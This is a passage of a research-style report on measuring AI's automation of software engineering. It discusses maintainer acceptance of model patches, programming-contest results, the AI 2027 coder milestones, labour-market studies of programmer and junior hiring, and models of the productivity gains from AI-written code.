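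METR also mixed in 47 of the original human patches, all of which the projects had already merged, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore treats 68% as a perfect score, so a model gets 50% if maintainers accept 34% of its patches. Even after this adjustment, the models scored about 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the automated tests.

METR warns against concluding that the models couldn't do the work. Each model had a single attempt, while a human contributor normally gets comments and revises. Better instructions might also have fixed many of the style problems. On the other hand, METR told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, although real projects often require tests. The study does show that, for these models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5, passing the tests was a very different standard from producing code a maintainer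 would merge.

METR and OpenAI seem to disagree about how often the tests reject good work, but their findings could easily both be right. When METR's maintainers looked at patches that had failed the tests, they found a valid one for only 1 of 27 bugs. That review couldn't detect tests that would reject a correct solution if the model never wrote one. METR's sample was also small and came from three repositories, while OpenAI examined problems that models kept failing.

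The natural test of a whole project is whether a client would accept it. The Remote Labor Index, a benchmark that the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released in October 2025, tests agents on complete freelance projects that people had already been paid to do. Human evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's version. At launch, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. That figure is a poor guide to what AI can do in software engineering in late 2026, because it is old and many of the projects involve design, animation or architecture.

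An agent can also score low on whole projects while scoring high on their parts. If a project has ten steps and the agent gets each one right 90% of the time, it will get all ten right only about 35% of the time, assuming failures are independent and nobody corrects them. Someone who counts steps would call this work 90% automated, even though most attempts would not produce a finished project.

Workers can also judge for themselves how well AI does their tasks. In a post about automating his own job, a researcher at Epoch AI proposes that people pick tasks they do regularly, try the best agents on them, and repeat the test as the agents improve. These workers know what good work looks like, but they may have reasons to hope the agent fails, which makes their verdicts harder to compare with other people's.

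### Tasks that people keep, drop or change

A model might be able to do a task that nobody gives it. In a study of AI and the labour market, Anthropic compares the tasks that AI could speed up in theory with those it sees people using Claude for. Authorising drug refills is in the first group, but Anthropic hasn't observed Claude doing it. Laws, special software and the need for a person to verify the result can prevent or delay such use. Benchmarks such as METR's measure what AI can do, whereas Anthropic's R&D index measures what it does at one company. The forecast "AI will be able to do 90% of engineering tasks" can come true years before the forecast "AI will do 90% of engineering tasks".

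A task can also disappear because AI meets the need behind it in another way. Several teams at OpenAI used to hold office hours, where researchers could get help with broken experiments. Attendance fell during 2026, and OpenAI says one team has stopped holding them. The number of questions in a main support channel has also fallen, and as far as OpenAI knows, the questions haven't moved to another channel run by people. Researchers still need help when experiments break, but they now seem to get much of it from agents. It makes sense to call this automation, even though the agents don't hold office hours themselves.

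Other tasks disappear because nobody needs the result any more. Epoch AI gives the example of a memo that summarises the main findings of a research project. If AI systems do the next project and can pass on what they know in some other way, perhaps no one will write the memo. AI hasn't done that task, so counting it as automated would be misleading, but so would counting it as a task that AI failed to do. It is probably best to remove such tasks from both the numerator and the denominator, and to report how many were removed.

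New tasks may be well worth doing, but they can inflate the percentage of tasks that AI does. According to OwnYourAI, the 2025 survey of Anthropic's staff found that 27% of the work they did with Claude, such as building nice-to-have dashboards, wouldn't have been done otherwise. Anthropic also found that 8.6% of Claude Code tasks were small fixes that people usually put off. Suppose AI does 40 of a team's 100 tasks, and the team then gives it 60 extra little jobs. AI now does 100 of 160 tasks, or 62.5%, but the engineers still have the same 60 tasks.

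A forecaster can avoid this by fixing the list of tasks at a certain date, as Amodei did with "today's" tasks in his five steps. The standard for accepting the work needs a date as well. METR notes that open-source maintainers may change what they ask for as AI writes and reviews more of the code. If they stop caring whether a patch follows the project's style because only agents will read it, many of the patches they rejected in METR's study would become acceptable, even if no model had become better at programming.

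## Outperforming the best engineers: who is compared, and at what

The claim that AI outperforms the best engineers may mean that it beat the best people in a particular contest, does every coding task better than they do, or could take over their work. Each meaning requires a different choice of people, tasks and terms of comparison.

| | AI wins a contest | AI is better at every coding task | AI could take over the work |
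|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | Whoever entered | The best engineer for each task | The staff it would replace |
| Tasks | The organisers' problems | All coding, including changes to large old programs | Everything the staff do |
| Time limit | Hours or days | Must be stated, because more time can change the winner | The project's deadlines |
| Computing budget | Often unlimited | Must be stated | What the employer will pay |
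| Attempts | Set by the rules | Must be stated | As many as the employer can check |
| Judge | Usually automated tests | Tests or expert reviewers | The employer and its customers |

Whether AI can outperform the best engineers at coding is a separate question from whether it can replace the engineers at a particular company. The engineers at the online shop are probably not among the best in the world, so AI could replace them without outperforming the best. A system that did outperform the best engineers at all coding might still be unable to replace the shop's engineers, because they also talk to customers and decide what to build.

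### Contests in 2025

The International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) is for university students. At its 2025 World Finals, each team of three had five hours and one shared computer to solve 12 problems, and a solution counted only if it passed all the hidden tests. OpenAI's system solved all 12, while the best human team solved 11. According to OpenAI's Mostafa Rohaninejad, quoted in Willison (2025), the system's first answer was correct for 11 problems, but it needed nine submissions for the hardest.

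Under ICPC rules, a wrong answer to a problem that a team later solves adds 20 minutes to the team's time, so those eight failures would have added 160 minutes. But time only separates teams that solved the same number of problems, so the penalty couldn't have moved OpenAI out of first place. With a limit of eight submissions per problem, OpenAI would have tied with the best team at 11 problems, and their times would have decided which ranked higher.

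OpenAI's system combined the already public GPT-5 with an experimental model that chose which answers to submit and solved the hardest problem itself, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest*. The system did not compete alongside the teams, but VentureBeat's *Google and OpenAI's coding wins at university competition* (2025) reports that it followed ICPC rules under supervision. Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved 10 problems, which would have placed it second among the university teams, according to Google DeepMind (2025).

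AtCoder, a Japanese contest site, holds yearly World Tour Finals for the strongest players in its contests. The finals have an algorithm division, where contestants need exact and efficient solutions to mathematical problems, and a heuristic division, where they compete for the highest score on an open-ended problem. OpenAI entered a model in the ten-hour heuristic final in 2025, and it came second to Przemysław Dębiak, a former OpenAI employee who competes as Psyho. heise online's *AI loses in coding duel* (2025) describes the model as specially adapted, although OpenAI has stressed that it didn't train its systems for particular contests.

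### Contests in 2026

OpenAI won both AtCoder divisions in July 2026. Contestants in the algorithm final had seven hours to solve five problems. OpenAI's system solved all five, including two that no human solved, and scored 8,300 points, while the best human scored 4,300, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026). The system had no internet access and ran on a model comparable to GPT-5.6. A small program around the model let it use more computing power on each problem.

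The heuristic final was a single problem spread over two days. Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) reports that the organisers had chosen a problem meant to help the humans. Dębiak guessed that people would have needed at least a few more days to match the AI's score, but stressed that this was hard to predict. The rules in AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic* (2026) required five minutes between submissions and based the final ranking on inputs that had not been used to test contestants' earlier submissions. This made it harder to win by adjusting a program to the provisional tests.

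Sakana AI, a Japanese company, had already won a smaller AtCoder contest with its ALE-Agent around the turn of the year. The four-hour heuristic contest cost the company about $1,300, mostly for using GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. *AI defeats all programmers at international tournament* (Aliyeva, 2026) describes the losers as "804 professional programmers", but Sakana AI calls them human participants, which doesn't imply that they were professionals.

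The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) is for secondary-school students. During the August 2026 contest, Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues ran a system from the chip company Nvidia on the same problems (*Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, 2026). It scored 535.4 out of 600. The top human, Xu Qiwen of China, scored 498.27, according to both the paper and Global Times' *China tops medal table at International Olympiad in Informatics* (2026).

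Like the students, Nvidia's system had two five-hour sessions, no internet access and 50 submissions per problem. But it ran on up to 760 specialised AI chips and could write 1,800 candidate programs for each problem before choosing 50 to submit. Ficek and colleagues acknowledge that the resources were not equal. The IOI did not supervise the run or include it in the official rankings.

The number of attempts made a large difference. On the 2025 problems, a general version of Nvidia's model averaged 304 points with one solution per problem. It averaged 502 with five rounds of ten submissions, using the scores from each round to improve its next programs. A gold medal required 438.3 points. Scores also varied by chance. When the researchers later ran their standard method five times on the 2026 problems, it scored between 495.0 and 545.8, with the worst run just short of Xu's score.

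There is no ICPC result for 2026 to add, because ICPC now lists that year's World Finals for April 2027.

### Altman's "number one"

Altman said in February 2025 that "maybe we'll hit number one by the end of this year", but he didn't name the ranking. He probably meant the one on Codeforces, a website that rates competitive programmers, because his figure of 175th for o3 matches the place that o3's published rating would have earned there. Some retellings made the forecast much broader. 21CTO's *OpenAI's Secret Internal Model Rivals Top Programmers* applied it to "programming ability" in general and presented it as an expectation, leaving out the "maybe".

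OpenAI doesn't seem to have reported ranking first on Codeforces in 2025, and its contest results suggest that it wasn't yet the best. It came first at ICPC, but only against students. It ranked sixth at the IOI, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal-level score* (2025). It lost the AtCoder heuristic final to Dębiak, and its models weren't good enough to compete in the algorithm division, as Understanding AI notes.

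The strongest evidence is a comment by Borys Minaiev, who works on reasoning models at OpenAI. During the 2026 algorithm final, he said that OpenAI couldn't have solved most of the problems six months earlier, The Decoder reports. Altman's deadline fell at almost exactly that time. The best human solved three of the five problems, so OpenAI's system would probably have lost then.

Altman's forecast was therefore most likely wrong about the date, by about half a year. A stricter verdict is hard to justify because he only said "maybe", and an unreleased system might have reached first place without outsiders knowing. The AtCoder finals also aren't a world ranking, although they bring together many of the people who would lead one. The forecast was still right if read as a prediction that AI would soon overtake the best competitive programmers.

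### Anthropic's hiring test

Anthropic gives a difficult take-home test to people applying to be performance engineers, whose job is to make programs run faster. In November 2025 it reported that Claude Opus 4.5 had scored higher within the two-hour limit than any applicant ever had. This test is closer to paid engineering work than a programming contest is. But the model's score came from combining several attempts and selecting among them, which an applicant can't do in the same way. Anthropic also said that the test doesn't measure collaboration, communication or the instincts engineers develop over years. The comparison also leaves out excellent engineers who never applied.

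The time limit also mattered. When Anthropic released the test as an open challenge in January 2026, it explained that the best humans could still beat Claude with unlimited time.

The same pattern had appeared on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks on which both people and AI systems get a numerical score. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) gives median human scores of 0.12 after two hours and 0.66 after eight. The best AI system at the time scored about 0.6, using the best of several attempts, which was far above the two-hour human median and slightly below the eight-hour one.

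### The superhuman coder and the automated coder

Lifland and Jurkovic wrote their forecast for *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress published in April 2025. It predicts when a leading AI company will have a "superhuman coder", a system that can do "any coding tasks that the best AGI company engineer does", but much faster and more cheaply. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.) The full definition combines three requirements:

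- **Quality:** the system can do the coding in AI research, in any area where the company's researchers are experts. It doesn't have to choose the experiments.
- **Speed:** on average, each agent finishes these tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer.
- **Cost:** with 5% of its computing, the company could run 30 times as many agents as it has research engineers.

A company with 100 research engineers would thus have to be able to run 3,000 agents on a twentieth of its computing, each doing in a day what takes the company's best engineer a month. A system that matched that engineer at everything would not be a superhuman coder if it worked only five times as fast, or if it needed so much computing that the company could run only a few copies. The forecast could therefore fail because the AI was too slow or needed too much computing, even if no engineer wrote better code than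 it did.

In December 2025, the same forecasters moved to a different milestone, the "automated coder". AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines this as a system that fully automates coding, meaning that it could replace an AI project's entire coding staff. This standard is easier to meet because the system doesn't have to be 30 times as fast as anyone. It also compares the AI with the whole staff instead of the best engineer. An AI could therefore qualify even if a star engineer still beat it at some tasks, provided the project could get its coding done without her.

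The automated coder belongs in the last column of the table, but it covers only part of the work there, since the people who decide what to build or which experiments to run could all keep their jobs. The automated coder also concerns AI companies, whose code and needs may differ a lot from those of a bank or a hospital.

The forecasters disagree about how good an automated coder would have to be. One of them writes, in a piece from AI Futures Project, that Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, expects it to need a lower success rate on shorter tasks than the writer does. Part of the disagreement is about how to measure tasks that many people do at the same time. A project that takes ten engineers a month could count as a one-month task or a ten-month task, and AI that can handle one-month tasks might be far from handling ten-month tasks.

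### From contests to ordinary engineering

Contest problems are short and fully specified, and their solutions don't have to fit into a large existing program. Contest results are therefore weak evidence of whether AI can do the rest of an engineer's coding, let alone take over the job.

Lifland and Jurkovic tried to list what would still be missing once AI had mastered RE-Bench, whose tasks are already closer to real work than contest problems are. The AI would have to make changes of more than 20,000 lines in files totaling over 500,000 lines, work from a vague description without ready-made tests, and handle several interdependent projects. They estimated how many months each step would take at the pace of progress in 2024. For working from vague descriptions without tests, Jurkovic's median was 3 months and Lifland's was 6, while two professional forecasters jointly estimated about 18.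 Lifland and Jurkovic admit that they estimated most of these steps much less rigorously than the growth in task length.

Such a list may also be incomplete. A critic quoted in *Comments on AI 2027* argues that people are bad at guessing which abilities a task requires, so they discover new gaps whenever AI closes the old ones. Chess is the usual example, since people once thought that playing it well would take general intelligence. *Comments on AI 2027* accepts the warning about chess, but replies that it was clearer that solving earlier benchmarks would be nowhere near enough for superhuman coding.

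Contest results have so far been a fairly good early sign of gains in ordinary work. OpenAI's system rose from the 49th percentile at the IOI in 2024 to the 98th in 2025. Between early 2025 and May 2026, Claude went from writing almost none of Anthropic's merged code to writing most of it. Forecasters can use contest results this way even if contest skill didn't cause the later gains, as long as the two keep moving together. They plausibly will when the same general-purpose models compete in contests and do ordinary work. For example, programmers could already use GPT-5 at work when it solved 11 of the 12 ICPC problems.

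A win by a specialised system is weaker evidence. Nvidia trained its model on solutions to thousands of contest problems, and Ficek and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to anything else.

The length of the delay is also unclear. Five months after OpenAI's perfect score at ICPC, Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's AI research and development, and that share rose to 26% over the next six months. These dates give only a rough idea because they involve different companies' models.

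## Job replacement: from one engineer's work to the demand for engineers

People who say that AI is replacing engineers may mean any of five outcomes. An employer may dismiss an engineer because AI now does her work, leave a vacancy unfilled, or hire fewer juniors. The occupation may shrink. Or employers may want fewer engineers than they would have wanted without AI, even if they employ more than ever. Only the last is job replacement in the strict sense.

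Researchers with the right records can count dismissals, vacancies, junior hires and people in an occupation, but they often have to take the employer's word that AI was the reason for a change. They have to estimate how many engineers employers would have wanted without AI, for example by comparing firms that use AI with similar firms that don't.

Suppose a firm has 100 engineers who double their output with AI. The firm keeps all of them but doesn't hire the 50 more it would have hired without AI.

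| Outcome | What to count | Result at this firm |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissals | Engineers who lost their jobs because AI does the work | 0 |
| Unfilled vacancies | Approved posts that the firm leaves empty | 50 if it had approved the posts, otherwise 0 |
| Fewer junior hires | Junior hires compared with an earlier year | Depends on how many it hired before |
| A smaller occupation | Change in the number of engineers employed | 0 |
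| Lower demand than without AI | Engineers it would have employed, minus those it does | 50 |

The firm can truthfully say that none of its engineers has lost a job to AI. But it would have hired 50 more people without AI, and those people will probably never know they missed out on a job there.

Counting how many engineers' work AI does overstates job replacement whenever a firm uses AI to make things it wouldn't have paid people to make. The firm would have needed 200 engineers to double its output without AI, so someone might say that AI does the work of 100. But without AI, the firm would have hired 50 and made do with less software.

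The percentage change in demand also depends on the comparison. Demand for engineers at this firm is the same as last year, but a third lower than it would have been without AI. Amodei doesn't specify which comparison he meant in his fifth step, where demand is 90% lower.

### Why one study found 47% and another 9%

Economists had a similar dispute before language models could write useful code. Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University estimated in *The Future of Employment* (2013) that 47% of US employment was at high risk of automation. Three years later, Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn put the figure at 9% in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*.

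Frey and Osborne rated whole occupations. With machine-learning researchers, they labelled 70 occupations as automatable or not, based on each occupation's tasks in O\*NET. They then trained a classifier on these labels, using nine O\*NET ratings of things that were hard for computers, such as manual dexterity, originality and persuasion. The classifier gave each of 702 occupations a probability of being automatable. The 47% is the share of workers whose occupation had a probability above 70%.

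Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn objected that people with the same job title do different things. They used an international survey in which workers reported their own tasks, estimated how those tasks related to Frey and Osborne's probabilities, and then predicted a separate risk for each worker. Frey and Osborne gave bookkeeping clerks, for example, a 98% probability of automation, but only about a quarter of those in the survey did their jobs without any teamwork or face-to-face contact.

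The 70% cut-off exaggerates the difference between the two estimates. Suppose 1,000 people share an occupation that Frey and Osborne give a 75% risk of automation. Their method counts all 1,000 as high risk. If the method based on workers' tasks gives them individual risks from 40% to 80%, with only 100 people above 70%, it counts only those 100. The number at high risk falls by 90%, but the average risk falls much less.

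Both studies estimated what technology could do, not how many people would lose their jobs. Frey and Osborne wrote that they made no attempt to estimate how many jobs would actually be automated. They measured none of the five outcomes. Frey and Osborne's 47% is closer to a forecast of task automation, with whole occupations as the tasks.

### Programmers and software developers

Frey and Osborne gave computer programmers a 48% probability of being automatable, but developers of application software only 4%. US statistics treat these as separate occupations, with developers designing software and programmers writing the code for it. This distinction suggests that AI threatens programmers far more than developers.

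In *AI and Coder Employment*, Crane and Soto (2026), two economists at the US Federal Reserve Board, tried to identify the jobs that involve the most programming. They explain that O\*NET has no programming rating for software developers, and that its list of their tasks makes it sound as if they mostly design things and meet clients. A rating based on that list came out fairly low. Crane and Soto overrode it because people who call themselves software developers or software engineers generally do write code.

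The two official categories have moved in opposite directions. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics put the number of computer programmers at about 147,000 in 2022 and 121,000 in 2024, a fall of 18%. Over the same two years, its figure for software developers, which includes software testers, rose from about 1.8 million to 1.9 million. A headline about disappearing programmers could therefore be accurate while the number of people who make software was growing. Some of the missing programmers may be doing the same work under a new title, because an employer who renames a programmer "software developer" moves her from one category to the other.

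The count also depends on whom the government asks. The Bureau's figures above come mainly from employers. The government also surveys households, and in that survey 0.288% of all workers were programmers in 2022 and 1.369% were software developers, according to Crane and Soto. About 158 million Americans were in work that year, so these shares amount to roughly 460,000 programmers, three times the number in the employers' figures, and 2.2 million developers. Many people apparently call themselves programmers when their employer calls them something else.

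Crane and Soto avoid part of this problem by grouping the occupations in which programming matters most as "coders", who make up about 3.7% of US workers. They found that the number of coders has kept growing since ChatGPT came out in November 2022, but much more slowly than before. The Decoder reported that the growth rate had nearly halved.

To find out whether coders were simply working in the wrong industries, Crane and Soto calculated how many there would be if they had remained a constant fraction of the workers in each industry:

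expected growth of coders = sum over industries of (share of coders in the industry × growth of the industry)

If half of all coders work in an industry that grows by 4% and half in one that shrinks by 2%, coder employment would be expected to grow by 1%. If it falls by 2% instead, something specific to coders accounts for the difference of 3 percentage points. After correcting for industry growth in this way, Crane and Soto found that coder employment is growing about 3% a year more slowly than before ChatGPT.

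Their study measures the size of an occupation, which hasn't shrunk, and then tries to estimate how large it would have been without AI. The estimate can't separate the effect of AI from anything else that affected coders from late 2022 onwards, such as the end of the pandemic hiring boom. The method can also miss effects of AI. About 40% of coders work for firms that mostly develop software and run computer systems for other companies. If those companies started using AI to write their own software, and the contractors cut all kinds of jobs as a result, the formula would count the lost coding jobs as part of the industry's decline rather than as an effect of AI. The method also doesn't separate out any extra demand from customers who want more software once it gets cheaper, an effect that TPRI (2026), a research group at Boston University, considers important.

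### Workers aged 22 to 25

Much of the debate about whether AI is already reducing employment concerns young workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) use records from the payroll company ADP that cover 3.5 to 5 million US employees a month. They divide occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could affect. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three.

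They get their headline figure of 19% from these two numbers. For every 100 young workers in exposed jobs in 2022, there would now be 110 if those jobs had grown as fast as the rest. There are 89, which is 19% fewer than 110. The 19% is therefore the gap between exposed jobs and other jobs, while the number of young workers in exposed jobs fell by 11%. Workers over 25 show no comparable gap.

The figure isn't specific to software either. It includes customer service and many other jobs, and the pattern looks much the same without computer occupations. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) reports from Stanford's 2026 AI Index that employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 has fallen by nearly 20% since late 2022, while employment of older developers at the same firms grew by 6–12%. Unlike the 19%, the nearly 20% figure is an actual fall in a single occupation.

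Brynjolfsson and colleagues' study mainly provides evidence about junior hiring, one of the five outcomes. They found that the gap opened because employers hired fewer young people into exposed jobs. The rate at which young workers left or lost those jobs fell at least as much as in the least exposed jobs, so there is little sign of dismissals.

It is less clear that AI is the reason. The less exposed jobs are mostly different kinds of work, so they don't show what would have happened to the exposed ones without AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive rather than causal. When they adjust for the share of people in each occupation who have a college degree, the difference between the most and least exposed groups drops from 18 percentage points to 9. The drop might mean that something other than AI has hurt graduates. But AI may be especially good at what people learn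 in college, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's effect.

The gap between the most and least exposed groups is also much smaller in national data. Between 2022 and 2024, it was about 13 points in the ADP records but only 2 in a large Census Bureau survey, which is too small to distinguish from chance. But in professional, information and financial services, the gap is similar in both sources, at 23 points in the ADP records and 21 in the survey. Those sectors are probably more relevant to software engineers than the national average.

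### Remote work as a rival explanation

Lambert and Schindler argue in *The Broken Ladder* (2026) that researchers may be blaming AI for the effects of remote work. Juniors need supervision and learn from the people around them. Both are harder when everyone works from home, so firms have less reason to hire juniors. The jobs people can do from home are largely the ones AI can affect, and software developers rank near the top on both measures.

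They examined 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. When they considered only AI, the junior share of new hires had fallen by around 5 percentage points by 2025 in occupations with much higher exposure (by two standard deviations). When they considered only remote work, they found about the same. They then included both, in effect comparing occupations equally suited to remote work but with different exposure to AI. The effect of remote work remained, while that of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero.

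The timing also favours Lambert and Schindler. The economist David Deming points out in Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* that the junior share of hiring began to fall in early 2022, several months before ChatGPT. AI can hardly have started the decline, but it could still have prolonged it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that the gap between the most and least exposed groups in their data kept widening until mid-2026, and correcting for remote work only reduces it from 18 points to 15. They also copied Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could and still found a link with AI. Payroll records and online career profiles seem to give different answers, and the two teams also define "junior" differently, one by age and the other by seniority.

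Lambert and Schindler measure the junior *share* of hires, not the number of junior hires. Suppose a firm used to hire 40 juniors and 60 experienced workers a year, and AI leads it to hire 20 and 30. Junior hiring has halved, but the junior share is still 40%, so a study of shares would find no effect. Something like this may have happened. According to *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026), Iscenko and Millet found that in jobs highly exposed to AI, advertisements for junior and senior roles have fallen roughly in parallel since spring 2022. Lambert and Schindler say that their evidence doesn't rule out strong effects of AI on the labour market.

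*Will AI Replace Juniors?* (Rost and Stephany, 2026) reports that Fairlie and Wu found no significant relative increase in unemployment among recent US college graduates. Unemployment isn't one of the five outcomes, and it counts only people who have no job and are looking for one. If a software company hires one fewer junior engineer, and the graduate who would have got the post works in a shop or stays at university, junior hiring falls without raising unemployment. Fairlie and Wu's result is therefore compatible with the fall that Brynjolfsson and colleagues found, but it counts against the stronger claim that AI has left large numbers of graduates without any work.

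Unemployment can also rise for reasons other than AI. According to OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that AI didn't explain the rise in unemployment among younger workers, and that companies are less likely to hire recent graduates for jobs that people can do remotely.

### Firms that bought GitHub Copilot

A more direct test is to compare firms that use AI with firms that don't. This comparison can mislead because firms choose whether to adopt AI, and early adopters were hiring more people even before they adopted it. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (Raymond and Dillon, 2026) avoids this problem in studying GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that launched for large companies in January 2023.

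The 5,414 firms in the study were already paying GitHub to host their code, and they reviewed their contracts on schedules that predated Copilot. Buying Copilot was easier during a review, because the lawyers, security staff and purchasing managers were meeting anyway. A firm with an early review was therefore more likely to get Copilot early, for reasons unrelated to its hiring plans.

A year after their reviews, firms were 20 percentage points more likely to have adopted Copilot than firms still awaiting review, and they hired 7.6% fewer technical workers a month. The review date changed the adoption decision at only a minority of firms, so the effect on hiring at those firms must have been much larger than 7.6%. Raymond and Dillon estimate that Copilot cut technical hiring at these firms by 29%, from about 55 people a quarter to 39. Hiring of junior software engineers fell by roughly 40%,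 while hiring of experienced ones didn't change.

This study covers nearly all of the five outcomes. Dismissals don't seem to have risen, since people left or lost their jobs at the same rate as before. The firms advertised fewer technical jobs, but the advertisements stayed up no longer than before, so the firms apparently wanted fewer people and weren't just struggling to find them. Junior hiring fell a lot. The number of technical workers didn't detectably change within the year, because 16 fewer hires a quarter is very little for firms that average 8,000 employees. The study compares these firms with similar ones whose reviews came later, so the fall in hiring is also an estimate of how much lower demand was than it would have been without Copilot.

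*Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* gives a plausible reason why firms adjust in this way. Dismissing people is expensive, and the firm loses knowledge that helps it use AI well. A firm that waits for people to leave gets the same reduction within a few years.

AI does not explain the whole slump in hiring. At firms that did not adopt Copilot during the study, the monthly hiring rate fell from 2.7% to 1.8% between January 2022 and December 2024. Raymond and Dillon estimate that downturns specific to certain occupations explain at least half of the fall in technical hiring after 2022.

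Dillon works for Microsoft, which owns GitHub, although it isn't clear which result the company would have preferred. A more important limitation is that the data end in June 2025. During the study, Copilot mainly completed code and answered questions, so the results may not apply to agents that carry out whole tasks. The results also cover only individual firms. Juniors whom these firms didn't hire may have found work at smaller ones, in which case the occupation lost fewer jobs than the estimate suggests. But if the firms with Copilot took customers from their competitors, the competitors may have hired fewer people too.

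Employers' plans suggest that AI may soon reduce hiring of experienced workers too. In mid-2026, Rost and Stephany surveyed managers at 1,435 German firms in manufacturing, information and other services. The managers expected AI to reduce their hiring of both entry-level and experienced workers over the next two years, with a stronger effect at entry level. They were less willing to use AI instead of a new entry-level employee when the work required judgement and knowledge of the context. Most of the jobs concerned are probably not in software engineering.

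## What one quantity implies about another

A common argument about AI and programming jobs goes like this:

1. AI writes 90% of the code.
2. So AI does 90% of the coding work.
3. So AI does most of an engineer's job.
4. So employers need far fewer engineers.

The quantity changes with each line, from code share to coding time to task automation to job replacement, though each line can sound like a restatement of the one before it.

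### From 90% of the code to 90% of the coding

Take two invented firms that count merged lines in the same way and both report a code share of 90%.

| Lines in one week | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| People would have written without AI | 5,000 | 4,500 |
| People write now | 500 | 4,500 |
| AI writes now | 4,500 | 40,500 |
| AI's share | 90% | 90% |
| Fall in the lines people write | 90% | 0% |

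At Firm A, AI writes nine tenths of the code that people would otherwise have written. At Firm B, people write as much code as before, and AI also writes dashboards, extra tests and small tools that nobody would have written by hand.

A conclusion about jobs depends on how much work engineers no longer have to do, and at Firm B AI hasn't relieved them of any. If all lines take about the same effort, one could still defend the inference by saying that AI does 90% of the coding at Firm B too, in the sense that it does 90% of the coding that now takes place there.

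Even at Firm A, coding time may have fallen by much less than 90%, because people probably keep the hardest lines for themselves. If the 500 lines they still write would have taken 40% of their coding time before AI, then AI has removed only 60% of that time.

Telling which firm a real company resembles also requires knowing how much its total output of code has grown. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, starts from Anthropic's report that its contributors each merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did in 2021–2024. If Claude wrote 80% of that, the other 20% would still be 1.6 times as much as a contributor used to merge. If Claude wrote 90%, the rest would be 0.8 times the old amount. On these numbers alone, Anthropic looks more like Firm B than Firm A. The real amount of human-written code is probably much lower, because Anthropic's 80% is a cautious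 figure. Still, most of Claude's code at Anthropic must be code that the same people wouldn't have written without it.

In a Redwood Research post, Greenblatt guesses that a 90% code share makes engineers less than twice as productive, because AI lets them easily produce a lot of code with very little value. A reader objected that engineers are responsible for the quality of the code they merge, and would be surprised if productivity rose less than fourfold when AI wrote 90% of *merged* code. But well-written code can still have little value, such as the code for a polished dashboard that few people use. The reader's figure also takes little account of the parts of the job that aren't coding.

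### From the coding to the job

Suppose AI removes 90% of the time engineers spend coding. They also plan, talk to users, review each other's changes and sit in meetings, so the effect on the whole job depends on how much of it was coding. If coding took 30% of their hours, AI saves 27% of the total. If checking the AI's code adds back 5% of the original total, the same output takes 100 − 27 + 5 = 78% of the hours it used to. This is a speed-up of 1 ÷ 0.78, or about 1.28 times.

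These inputs are illustrative, and others give quite different results:

| Coding's share of the job | Coding time AI removes | Extra checking, as a share of all hours | Hours left | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 90% | 5% | 78% | 1.28 |
| 30% | 100% | 0% | 70% | 1.43 |
| 30% | 90% | 27% | 100% | 1.00 |
| 50% | 90% | 5% | 60% | 1.67 |

Under Amdahl's law, a principle from computer science, speeding up one part of a process can't save more time than that part took. If coding takes 30% of engineers' time, even instant, flawless code would make them only 1.43 times as fast. If AI took over 90% of the whole job, engineers would spend a tenth as long on each piece of software, which would make them ten times as fast.

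The calculation assumes that every piece of software needs as much of the other work as before. Kwa's defence of a larger effect drops this assumption. A researcher who would have spent a day working out which of three designs is best might now have AI build all three and compare them, so that extra code makes up for less thinking. Kwa models this with a standard formula from economics, the Cobb–Douglas production function, which gives

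speed-up = M^β

where *M* is the factor by which code output has grown and *β* is the share of time that went on coding before AI. With *M* = 8 and *β* = 0.5, Anthropic's researchers would be 2.83 times as productive, even if AI helped them with nothing but code.

Kwa shows that the overall gain depends little on how well extra code can replace other work. If code is a poor replacement, researchers will shift their time to other things. To still merge eight times as much code, they must be coding about 23 times as fast, which frees up a lot of time. If code is a good replacement, they will spend most of their day on it and need to code only about five times as fast. The overall gain is 2.75 in one case and 2.91 in the other.

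The estimate is much more sensitive to *β*, which Kwa set at about the median of what people told him was reasonable. With *β* at 30% instead of 50%, the formula gives a gain of 1.87. The gain would also be smaller if AI made code longer for the same job. In METR's 2025 trial, developers' finished changes had somewhere between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use AI. Using a middle value of 1.83, Kwa calculates that Anthropic's useful code has grown 4.4-fold instead of eightfold. With that figure, a more detailed version of his model, in which AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, gives a gain of about 2.

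Kwa's best guess is 2.5. He notes that others at METR disagree and that only Claude has checked his mathematics. His argument shows that 1.28 may be too low for a firm where code can replace a lot of other work, but it doesn't support a figure close to ten.

### Measured speed-ups

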